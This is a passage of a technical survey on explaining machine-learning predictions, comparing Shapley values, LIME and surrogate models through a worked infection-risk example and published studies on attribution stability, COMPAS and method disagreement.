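Sampling the features independently gives fever, cough and the white-cell count Shapley values of 0.225, 0.225 and 0. Sampling them as they occur together in the records gives 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1. Both sets add up to 0.45, but the second assigns 0.1 to the white-cell count, which the model does not use.

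The count gets this credit because, in the records, a patient with a raised count always has a fever. Whichever of the two becomes known first gets the whole gain. The three signs can become known in six orders, and the count comes before fever in three of them. It gains 0.15 in the two where cough is still unknown at that point, and 0.3 in the one where cough is already known. It gains nothing in the other three orders, so its average gain is 0.6/6 = 0.1.

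Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider such credit a mistake. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the patient's body. To find out what one input does, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they would have been anyway, which amounts to independent sampling. They checked this on linear models, where a feature's correct contribution is known to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Independent sampling came closer to that answer. They conclude that independent sampling, which Lundberg and Lee had meant only as an approximation, was right from the start, and that attempts to improve on it were misguided.

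The usual objection to independent sampling is that it relies on the model's outputs for impossible patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accept both objections and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether people will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, in that order, reset them to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the ranking from independent sampling, because resetting a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

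Chen and colleagues' other example concerns scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped, which is what a researcher choosing genes for further tests would want. But independent sampling did about as well when they trained a model that itself spreads its weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

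Giving importance to a feature the model doesn't use could also reveal that the model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its designers left out. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional sampling still gave the index some importance because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs.

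*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that a feature's value should depend on why the features are correlated. The causal values equal those from independent sampling if the features share a common cause, and those from conditional sampling if the features influence each other. An infection can cause both a fever and a raised white-cell count, so on this view the count would again get a value of zero. The drawback is that the analyst must know the causes, which Janzing and colleagues' argument does not require.

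Independent sampling gives the faithful answer here for a doctor who asks why the program returned 0.7. Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. But it requires querying the model about patients with a fever and a normal white-cell count, or the reverse. Sampling that follows the records avoids these patients, so it cannot distinguish this model from one that uses the white-cell count instead of fever. It would return 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1 for both.

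### Running the same explanation twice

LIME and KernelSHAP usually sample at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different numbers. In the infection model, with n copies of equal weight, the fever coefficient varies around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.3/√n, which is 0.03 for 100 copies and 0.004 for 5,000. The white-cell coefficient varies just as much around zero, so in a small sample it will usually be nonzero even though the model ignores the white-cell count.

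Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME and KernelSHAP to repeatedly explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than KernelSHAP. However, KernelSHAP had the advantage of more sampling. It sampled 1,500 groups of features and averaged each over 40 background records, while LIME used only 5,000 altered copies of each person's record.

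Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the same forest. The value KernelSHAP assigned to age changed by more than it normally varies between runs in all six versions of this test, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the reruns, an analyst could have mistaken random variation in LIME's other four results for an effect of the age bands.

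More realistic copies do not necessarily make the explanations more consistent. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two variants that fill the hidden parts of an image with plausible content instead of a uniform colour. It ran each method ten times on each of 100 images. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889 for consistency and the variants scored 0.852 and 0.723, where 1 means that all ten runs ranked the most important patches identically.

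Testing for this kind of instability takes little computation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME several times on the same image and averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) used a different measure and found that a handful of runs usually gives a good estimate of stability. On two of its datasets, including one about diabetes, SHAP returned nearly the same values every time.

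If the runs disagree, the simplest remedy is a larger sample. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. But with a width below 1 and more than about ten features, their theorem requires so many copies that it is of little practical use.

Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, discuss two other remedies. One uses statistical tests to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs. The other fits the surrogate only to real records, which also avoids impossible patients. But where similar patients are scarce, the surrogate is fitted to very few cases. Maratea and Ferone add that the cases people most want explained are often the difficult ones near the boundary between two diagnoses, where explanations are least reliable.

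Fixing the random seed, as the makers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore did, makes the runs identical but no more accurate. Even a very large sample removes only the random error. The fever coefficient in the infection model, calculated exactly without sampling, is still 0.3 at one width and 0.48 at another, although LIME would pass a stability test at either width.

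## What a sum of feature contributions cannot express

LIME and SHAP would misdescribe the infection model even with unlimited samples. In its formula, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C, fever raises the risk only when there is also a cough, and a sum with one number per sign cannot express that condition.

| Patient | Fall in the model's risk if the fever goes | LIME's coefficient for fever (equal weights) | SHAP value of fever |
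|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Fever, no cough | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

LIME's 0.3 is the average of the two true effects, 0.6 and 0, so it is wrong for both patients. SHAP gives the second patient's fever 0.075, the average of 0.15 and 0, because learning about the fever raises the average risk by 0.15 if the cough is still unknown and by 0 if the cough is known to be absent.

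With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME's coefficients for the first patient would be close to 0.6 each for fever and cough. Each coefficient is correct for removing that sign alone, but their sum implies that removing both would lower the risk by 1.2, to −0.5, when it would fall by only 0.6. A sum can be right about any two of these changes (removing the fever, the cough or both), but not all three.

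### Why contributions may be no better than guessing

People often read a feature's contribution as a forecast of how the model's output would change if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reading can be worthless for any method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a baseline set of cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a straight path from a baseline case to the case in question. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

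Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a doctor sees only the contributions and has to decide whether the model's risk rises or falls with temperature near the patient's own value. The doctor may use any rule, including a random one. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose risk rises, that the doctor answers "rises". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models whose risk falls, that the doctor answers "falls". The theorem states that

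specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no rule based on the contributions beats these.

To see why, suppose that two models take temperature as their only input, and that both return a risk of 0.4 at 38.5 °C and average 0.3 over the baseline patients. Completeness then requires temperature to contribute 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 in both. But around 38.5 °C, risk may rise with temperature in one model and fall in the other, as long as their outputs at more distant temperatures bring both averages to 0.3. By adjusting those distant outputs, we can combine any behaviour near 38.5 °C with any contribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because some of those models use only temperature.

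The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such constructions. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models do not. The feature must also take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover the yes-or-no signs of the infection model. The result concerns the worst case. It shows that every rule fails for some model, but not that contributions mislead about most models in use.

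Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. They considered curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the contribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of these curves.

They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the contributions predicted the change. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, which they fitted to copies drawn close to the case, and two gradient methods did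 much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than the other methods on images.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a much weaker criterion, calling an explanation informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model might otherwise have made for other cases. Exact SHAP values fail even this test if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but pass it if the depth has a fixed limit. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can produce any set of predictions for a finite sample of other patients without changing that average or those outputs.

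The same is true of additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution in them exactly. So a doctor can have a correct SHAP explanation of one patient's prediction and still learn nothing from it about the next patient's. Günther and colleagues suspect that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

For a doctor who wants to know what the model would return without the fever, the obvious remedy is to query it. One extra query gives the answer for the infection patient, 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach generally and show what it costs. Suppose that a model's output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. They query the model at n random points in that range. The test never reports an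 effect where there is none, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries are enough to reach 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

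### Credit for features the model is not using

Shapley values can also credit features that have no effect on the prediction at hand. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that switches between two formulas:

f = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0

f = X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0.

The features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When X₆ is negative, changing X₃ or X₄ does not affect the model's output. A clinical counterpart would be a model that adds two laboratory values for younger patients and two different ones for older patients.

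X₃ and X₄ nevertheless get Shapley values of x₃/4 and x₄/4, while X₁ and X₂ get 3x₁/4 and 3x₂/4. In half of the orders in which the features can become known, X₃ comes before X₆. There is then still an even chance that the second formula applies, so learning x₃ changes the average output by x₃/2. In the other half, X₆ is already known, and learning x₃ changes nothing. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, X₁ gets 0.15 and X₃ gets 0.2, even though the model uses X₁ and not X₃.

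When the features are independent, Amoukou and Brunel's theorem gives the Shapley values for any model that divides the cases into box-shaped regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. Under the theorem, a patient's Shapley values can depend on formulas from regions the patient is not in. A feature that appears in no formula and no boundary still gets zero, as the white-cell count did under independent sampling. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, and Amoukou and Brunel argue that the same problem arises with them.

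They found the same fault in LIME. In simulations with the two-formula model, they checked how often the two features in use ranked in the top two, excluding X₆. Those features filled 53% of the top two places in LIME's rankings and 41% in the Shapley rankings. The Shapley figure is surprisingly low, because exact Shapley values would give those features about 80% of the places by the formulas above. The simulation may therefore contain other errors.

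Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each prediction is without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar results and reports the group's average as the explanation for each member. R-LOCO filled 97% of the places correctly for the two-formula model, but only 67% for a model containing products of features. It works well only if its groups match the model's regions.

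### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to decide which features matter to a classification. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

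Suppose the infection model diagnoses an infection when the risk exceeds 0.5. For the patient with a fever but no cough, the missing cough alone guarantees a negative diagnosis, so the fever is irrelevant. If we code the diagnosis as 1 or 0 and calculate its Shapley values, the fever still gets a value of 0.125.

A feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can even get the largest Shapley value. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's models has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 only if the fourth is present and exactly two of the other three are. When all four are present, it returns 0, and it would still return 0 if the fourth were absent. Yet the fourth feature's Shapley value is 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others, because its presence raises the output in many other cases. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such a model exists for every number of features from four upwards.

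Such proofs do not show how common the fault is. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) measures its frequency in a published diagnostic tree that uses findings such as neck stiffness, seizures and petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin). For 151 of the 768 possible combinations of findings (19.7%), an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In six other models, the share was between 11.5% and 33.3%. The calculation for the diagnostic tree counts every combination equally, however rare, so the share among real patients could be quite different.

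*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that critics could object that the early examples might be unusual and that they treat class labels as numbers. The second objection does not apply to an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), because its model outputs a number. The output is always 1 if the first feature is present. If the first feature is absent, the output is 1.5 with the second feature and −0.5 without it.

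When both features are present, the first alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning that the first feature is present raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is still unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already known. These two changes cancel, so the second feature's Shapley value is 0.25, the whole difference between the output and its overall average.

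Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* that the problem lies in the payoff SHAP divides, an average output, rather than in Shapley's rule for dividing it. One remedy is to give a group of features a payoff of 1 if knowing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The first feature in their example then gets all the credit. For the infection patient, fever and cough get ½ each, but they would also get ½ each if the model diagnosed an infection from either sign alone. The corrected scores show which signs are relevant, but not whether the diagnosis needs both.

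### A different question, or a longer sum

One defense of SHAP is that its critics expect it to explain something it does not measure. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes explaining a prediction relative to a background population, as SHAP does, from explaining the change between two particular cases. Fever's 0.225 is correct as an explanation of the first kind. The same defense applies to much of Huang and Marques-Silva's argument, since a feature can move the average prediction without being needed to guarantee this particular one.

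The reply defends the calculation but not the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares patients' survival between treatments. But effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero, as in Létoffé and colleagues' example.

Another reply is to add the missing terms. If LIME's regression for the infection model includes a term for fever and cough together, the best fit is the model itself, 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C. Shapley calculations can also keep joint effects separate. Knowing only about the fever or only about the cough raises the patient's average risk by 0.15, while knowing about both raises it by 0.45. The remaining 0.15 is a joint effect, which Shapley's rule would otherwise split equally between the two symptoms.

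Reporting the joint effect separately is more informative, but it still makes fever and cough look as if each had an effect of its own, which neither has in the formula. The separate gains of 0.15 arise because half of the background patients have the other sign. If we compare the patient with one person who has neither sign, fever and cough each add nothing alone, and the joint effect is 0.6. *Aumann-SHAP* makes this kind of comparison between two cases. It also criticises splitting joint effects equally, because an equal split ignores how the output changes on the way from one case to the other.

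Including joint effects makes an explanation longer. The Sepsis ImmunoScore's 22 inputs form 231 possible pairs and 1,540 possible groups of three. An analyst who shows the doctor only some of their joint effects has to decide which to leave out.

### Surrogates that can bend

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces LIME's weighted sum with a more flexible surrogate. It is built from hinge functions, which are flat on one side of a threshold and slope on the other, and can include products of them. Unlike LIME, the method also draws the altered copies only from a ball around the case. In tests on five datasets, with three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths, its average error in reproducing the black box's outputs was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

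A linear surrogate can achieve most of that gain. LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but fits a weighted sum, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. With the hinge functions, the error was 32% lower than LEMON's. Shrestha and colleagues measured the errors on copies drawn from the same ball, which favours the two methods that had trained on such copies. But for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default width, the flexible surrogate had a higher error (0.287) than LEMON (0.228).

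In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a decision tree as the surrogate and replace its sharp thresholds with gradual ones so that they can fine-tune the whole tree at once. They explain a neural network on eight datasets and measure each surrogate's fit by R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
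|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the weighted sum on seven of the eight datasets, but the weighted sum did best on Ames Housing. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement. The neural tree also takes more computation, and its explanations can vary more between runs. On Digits, a set of handwritten numeral images, the average similarity between its repeated explanations was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the weighted sum. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may help an analyst find a more faithful explanation, but the analyst would still have to determine which explanation is more faithful.

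Neither team shows that people can read the new surrogates as easily as a short sum. Shrestha and colleagues say that hinge functions are about as interpretable as linear regression, but they did not test this with users. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that a reader can follow a case from the top of the tree to a leaf and extract a rule. With gradual thresholds, though, a case goes partly down several branches and the output mixes the values of their leaves, so a single path only approximates the surrogate, which itself approximates the black box.

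To compare explanations between runs, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos reduce each surrogate to a list with one importance score per feature. For the infection model, such a list would again leave out that fever matters only with a cough, even if the surrogate tree had captured this.

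## When the surrogate gives the same answers for different reasons

Even a surrogate that captures joint effects can name the wrong features. The infection model calculates its risk from fever and cough, as 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C. If we put the raised white-cell count, W, in place of fever, we get the surrogate

g = 0.1 + 0.6 · W · C.

In the records, the patients with a raised count are exactly those with fever, so g returns the model's risk for every one of them. It is also short, and most doctors would find it plausible. But it contains a sign that the model never uses and omits one that it does. The error shows only for patients unlike those in the records:

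| Patient | In the records? | Model's risk | Surrogate's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, raised count | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cough and raised count, no fever | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fever and cough, normal count | No | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The second patient could be the first one after a dose of paracetamol. The drug lowers the fever, the count stays high, and the model's predicted risk drops to 0.1. A doctor who relied on the surrogate would not connect the drop in risk with the drug, and might mistake it for a sign of recovery.

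Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, and g is not the only formula that fits them. We can add K · (F − W) to the model's formula, for any number K, without changing any recorded patient's risk, because F − W is zero for all of them. With K = 10, a raised count lowers the risk by 10 and fever raises it by at least 10, which is absurd, but the formula still fits the records perfectly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that the explanations of a model and of its surrogate can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

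### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin's argument that a useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and so cannot be trusted, has four steps:

1. In the field's usual sense, an explanation is a separate model that should reproduce most of a black box's behaviour.
2. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong about it for some inputs.
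4. Users cannot tell whether their own case is one of these, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The third step applies to models that are too complex to read, but not to models that are only kept secret. A short tree reproduces every diagnosis of the infection model, but a hospital might keep using the original because it had bought it. Rudin allows for this case by saying that such a model would have been interpretable in the first place.

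The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can query the black box can run both models on the patient and check whether the outputs match. LIME's software also reports the surrogate's prediction, which for the infection patient was 0.55 instead of 0.7. The comparison fails only when the two models give the same output for different reasons.

One could also object that an account can leave something out without being false. "Among patients with a cough, fever raises the risk by 0.6" is true of the infection model, although it doesn't cover patients without a cough. Four queries can check it: a patient with a cough, with and without fever, at a normal and at a raised count. Rudin accepts a similar point, that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. For example, a decision tree may have a thousand branches, but each patient follows only one.

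This objection holds for statements that specify their limits, but most surrogates don't specify theirs. A formula such as g returns a risk for every patient. It also swaps one sign for another, so it is not just incomplete. Rudin proposes calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" or "trends". As a summary, g is correct, because recorded patients with a cough and a raised count do get a high risk, but it misdescribes how the model calculates that risk.

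An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of a dog photograph, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so they don't explain why a network would prefer one label to the other.

### Race and the COMPAS score

A more important misconception, according to Rudin, is that a surrogate must use the same features as the black box if its outputs are almost the same. The main example is COMPAS, the secret program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

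*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica, describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicts whether a defendant's score is medium or high rather than low. Its inputs are race, sex, age bracket, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

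Being Black had a coefficient of 0.477 in the regression. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the predicted chance of a medium or high score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black, the source of ProPublica's figure of "45 percent more likely". ProPublica's accompanying article described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race", although ProPublica also reported that race is not among the questions behind the score.

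Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a regression that models the effect of either one slightly wrong can use race to compensate. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the COMPAS score. They estimated its dependence on age from the lowest score at each age, which followed a curve rather than a straight line. They then subtracted this age component and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest, with and without race. For the general score, the typical errors were 0.506 to 0.562 with race and 0.520 to 0.572 without it. They argue that the success of a surrogate that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, since a surrogate without race did almost as well. They suspect that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for.

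Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for treating the effect of age as a straight line. The published regression uses three age brackets instead, but these have a similar weakness because they ignore age differences within each bracket. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the age part of the score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, all within one bracket. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the regression's estimate for race could still include some of the effect of age.

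The reconstruction doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race either, because a surrogate can closely match its scores without using the same inputs. Including race lowered the error slightly in all eight comparisons (four for general and four for violent reoffending), and the researchers had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which they expected to be closely correlated with race. The number of inputs is also disputed. Rudin and colleagues put it at 137, but equivant, which owns the program, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items play no part in the risk score.

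It would be better to examine all the accurate surrogates together. Fisher and colleagues, cited by Rudin and colleagues, searched the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race. For the infection model, the same search would find surrogates that ignore the white-cell count and others that use it instead of fever. The analyst would then know that the records cannot show which measurements the model uses.

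*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica in a journal of the US federal courts, concludes that the news organisation failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. But one of ProPublica's findings did not need a surrogate, because it compared scores directly with outcomes. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Whether that difference is unfair is a separate question that does not depend on which inputs the program uses.

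### ShapGAP: comparing the attributions

If matching outputs are not enough, an analyst can also compare the two models' feature attributions. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed a measure called ShapGAP:

ShapGAP = (1/n) · Σ d(S_f(xᵢ), S_g(xᵢ)).

Here S_f(xᵢ) is the list of the black box's SHAP values for case i, S_g(xᵢ) is the surrogate's list for the same case, and d is the distance between them. The formula averages this distance over n cases. d can be the straight-line distance or the cosine distance, which compares the proportions of the two lists and ignores their overall size.

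For the infection model and the surrogate g, with independent sampling, the SHAP values are as follows (in the order fever, cough, white-cell count):

| Recorded patient | Model | Surrogate | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 0.225, 0.225, 0 | 0, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Fever and raised count | 0.075, −0.225, 0 | 0, −0.225, 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
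| Cough only | −0.225, 0.075, 0 | 0, 0.075, −0.225 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| None | −0.075, −0.075, 0 | 0, −0.075, −0.075 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The four groups are equally common, so ShapGAP is 0.21 with the straight-line distance and 0.5 with the cosine distance, even though the outputs match perfectly. But ShapGAP detects the difference between the models only with independent sampling, because sampling that follows the records gives both models the same SHAP values and a ShapGAP of zero.

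Mariotti and colleagues applied ShapGAP to breast-cancer and German credit data, with a random forest as the black box. Logistic regression reproduced the forest's classifications better than small decision trees did, and was also more accurate. But its ShapGAP was much larger, so an analyst who chose by fidelity alone would have picked the surrogate whose attributions least resembled the forest's.

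They conclude that the trees give the more faithful explanations. That is plausible, but a small ShapGAP shows only that two models have similar SHAP values, and SHAP can assign importance to features that have no effect on a prediction. The straight-line distance can also mislead, because software often reports SHAP values for a logistic regression in log-odds and those for a forest in probabilities.

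ShapGAP also poses a practical difficulty because it requires SHAP values for the black box, and an analyst who has those already has an explanation that doesn't depend on the surrogate. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which compares how models rank their features by SHAP value, likewise notes that the ideal check would calculate the values on the original simulator. Other comparisons don't use SHAP. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes one based on the smallest changes to a case that would alter each model's answer.

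### Language models that agree on the answer

Outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of a closed language model, so many researchers study an open one and hope the findings carry over. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

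Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. For each pair of models they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for the effects fell to 0.168.

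These figures suggest that the models agree on the answer much more than on the reasons for it. However, two competent models will both lean towards yes when the answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which raises the first figure even if they have little else in common. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Questions | Agreement on preferences | Agreement on effects of deletions |
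|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal is hard to interpret because keeping only the questions on which both models favor the same answer leaves less variation in their preferences to compare. Agreement on the reasons is still far from complete. The researchers estimate that random variation between runs would allow an r² of at least 0.913.

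Some of a surrogate's explanations transfer to the black-box model better than others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. Qwen's guess was right for 82% of the top third and 47% of the rest. Its confidence in its answer did not help predict when its guess would be right. The test excluded the GPT-5 and Claude models because their providers do not reveal the probabilities it needs.

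### When retraining changes the reasons

Correlated features can also lead two black boxes trained on the same data to use different features. Suppose the hospital retrains its infection model on the same records. Fever and the white-cell count are interchangeable in those records, so the new model might be 0.1 + 0.6 · W · C. This formula was an unfaithful surrogate for the old model, but it is exactly what the new model computes, so a faithful explanation of the new model has to include the white-cell count.

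Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a theorem about feature rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They call a ranking faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (Completeness here is unrelated to whether contributions add up to the prediction.) If retraining can reverse the importance of two features, no ranking has all three properties.

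To prove this, suppose the old model relies more on fever and the new one more on the count. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This conflict arises even when each model is explained correctly, and Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly.

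How much the theorem matters depends on how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models gave the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable, as were six of the nine health-related datasets in a targeted survey.

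A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair of features is unstable, so the figure does not mean that most rankings are unreliable from top to bottom. This criterion also makes datasets with many features more likely to fail. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. But some of the reversals involve features that researchers care about. In breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter of the cell nuclei ranked above the largest area in about half of 50 retrained models and below it in the rest.

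Correlated features reverse order only if they are also of similar importance. In a set of loan records, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and their order never changed.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie between two features when the average does not separate them. This is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease than to a doctor asking about one patient's risk, because a single model produced that risk and the average may not describe that model.

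A surrogate is also a trained model, so it is subject to the same reversals. If an analyst refits it to an unchanged black box and it switches from relying on fever to relying on the white-cell count, at least one of the two explanations is wrong. If the hospital retrained the black box between the two fits, both may be right.

### When explanation methods disagree

Even for a single prediction by a single model, different explanation methods can name different features as important. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. Nearly all said the sizes of the importance scores can't be compared between methods. They said explanations disagreed if the most important features, their order or their signs differed.

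Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a network's gradients. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the methods in pairs, counting how many of each method's top eleven words had the same rank in both lists. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten did. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches, while the pixel rankings of two gradient methods had almost no correlation (0.001).

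Such differences do not always mean a method has failed. LIME gives the infection patient's fever 0.3 and SHAP gives it 0.225 because they measure different things. But few people seem to choose a method by what it measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

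Agreement between methods would not prove much either. Two methods that query the infection model only about recorded patients could agree that the white-cell count matters as much as fever, and both would be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods a goal of training. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement that designers have trained into a model is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Designers can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

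## Measuring how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's answers

One way to choose between conflicting explanations is to test how closely each surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. A poor match is reason enough to distrust a surrogate, but a surrogate can match the outputs well and still identify the wrong features, as the white-cell count showed. Analysts measure the match in several ways, and the same surrogate can score well on one measure and badly on another.

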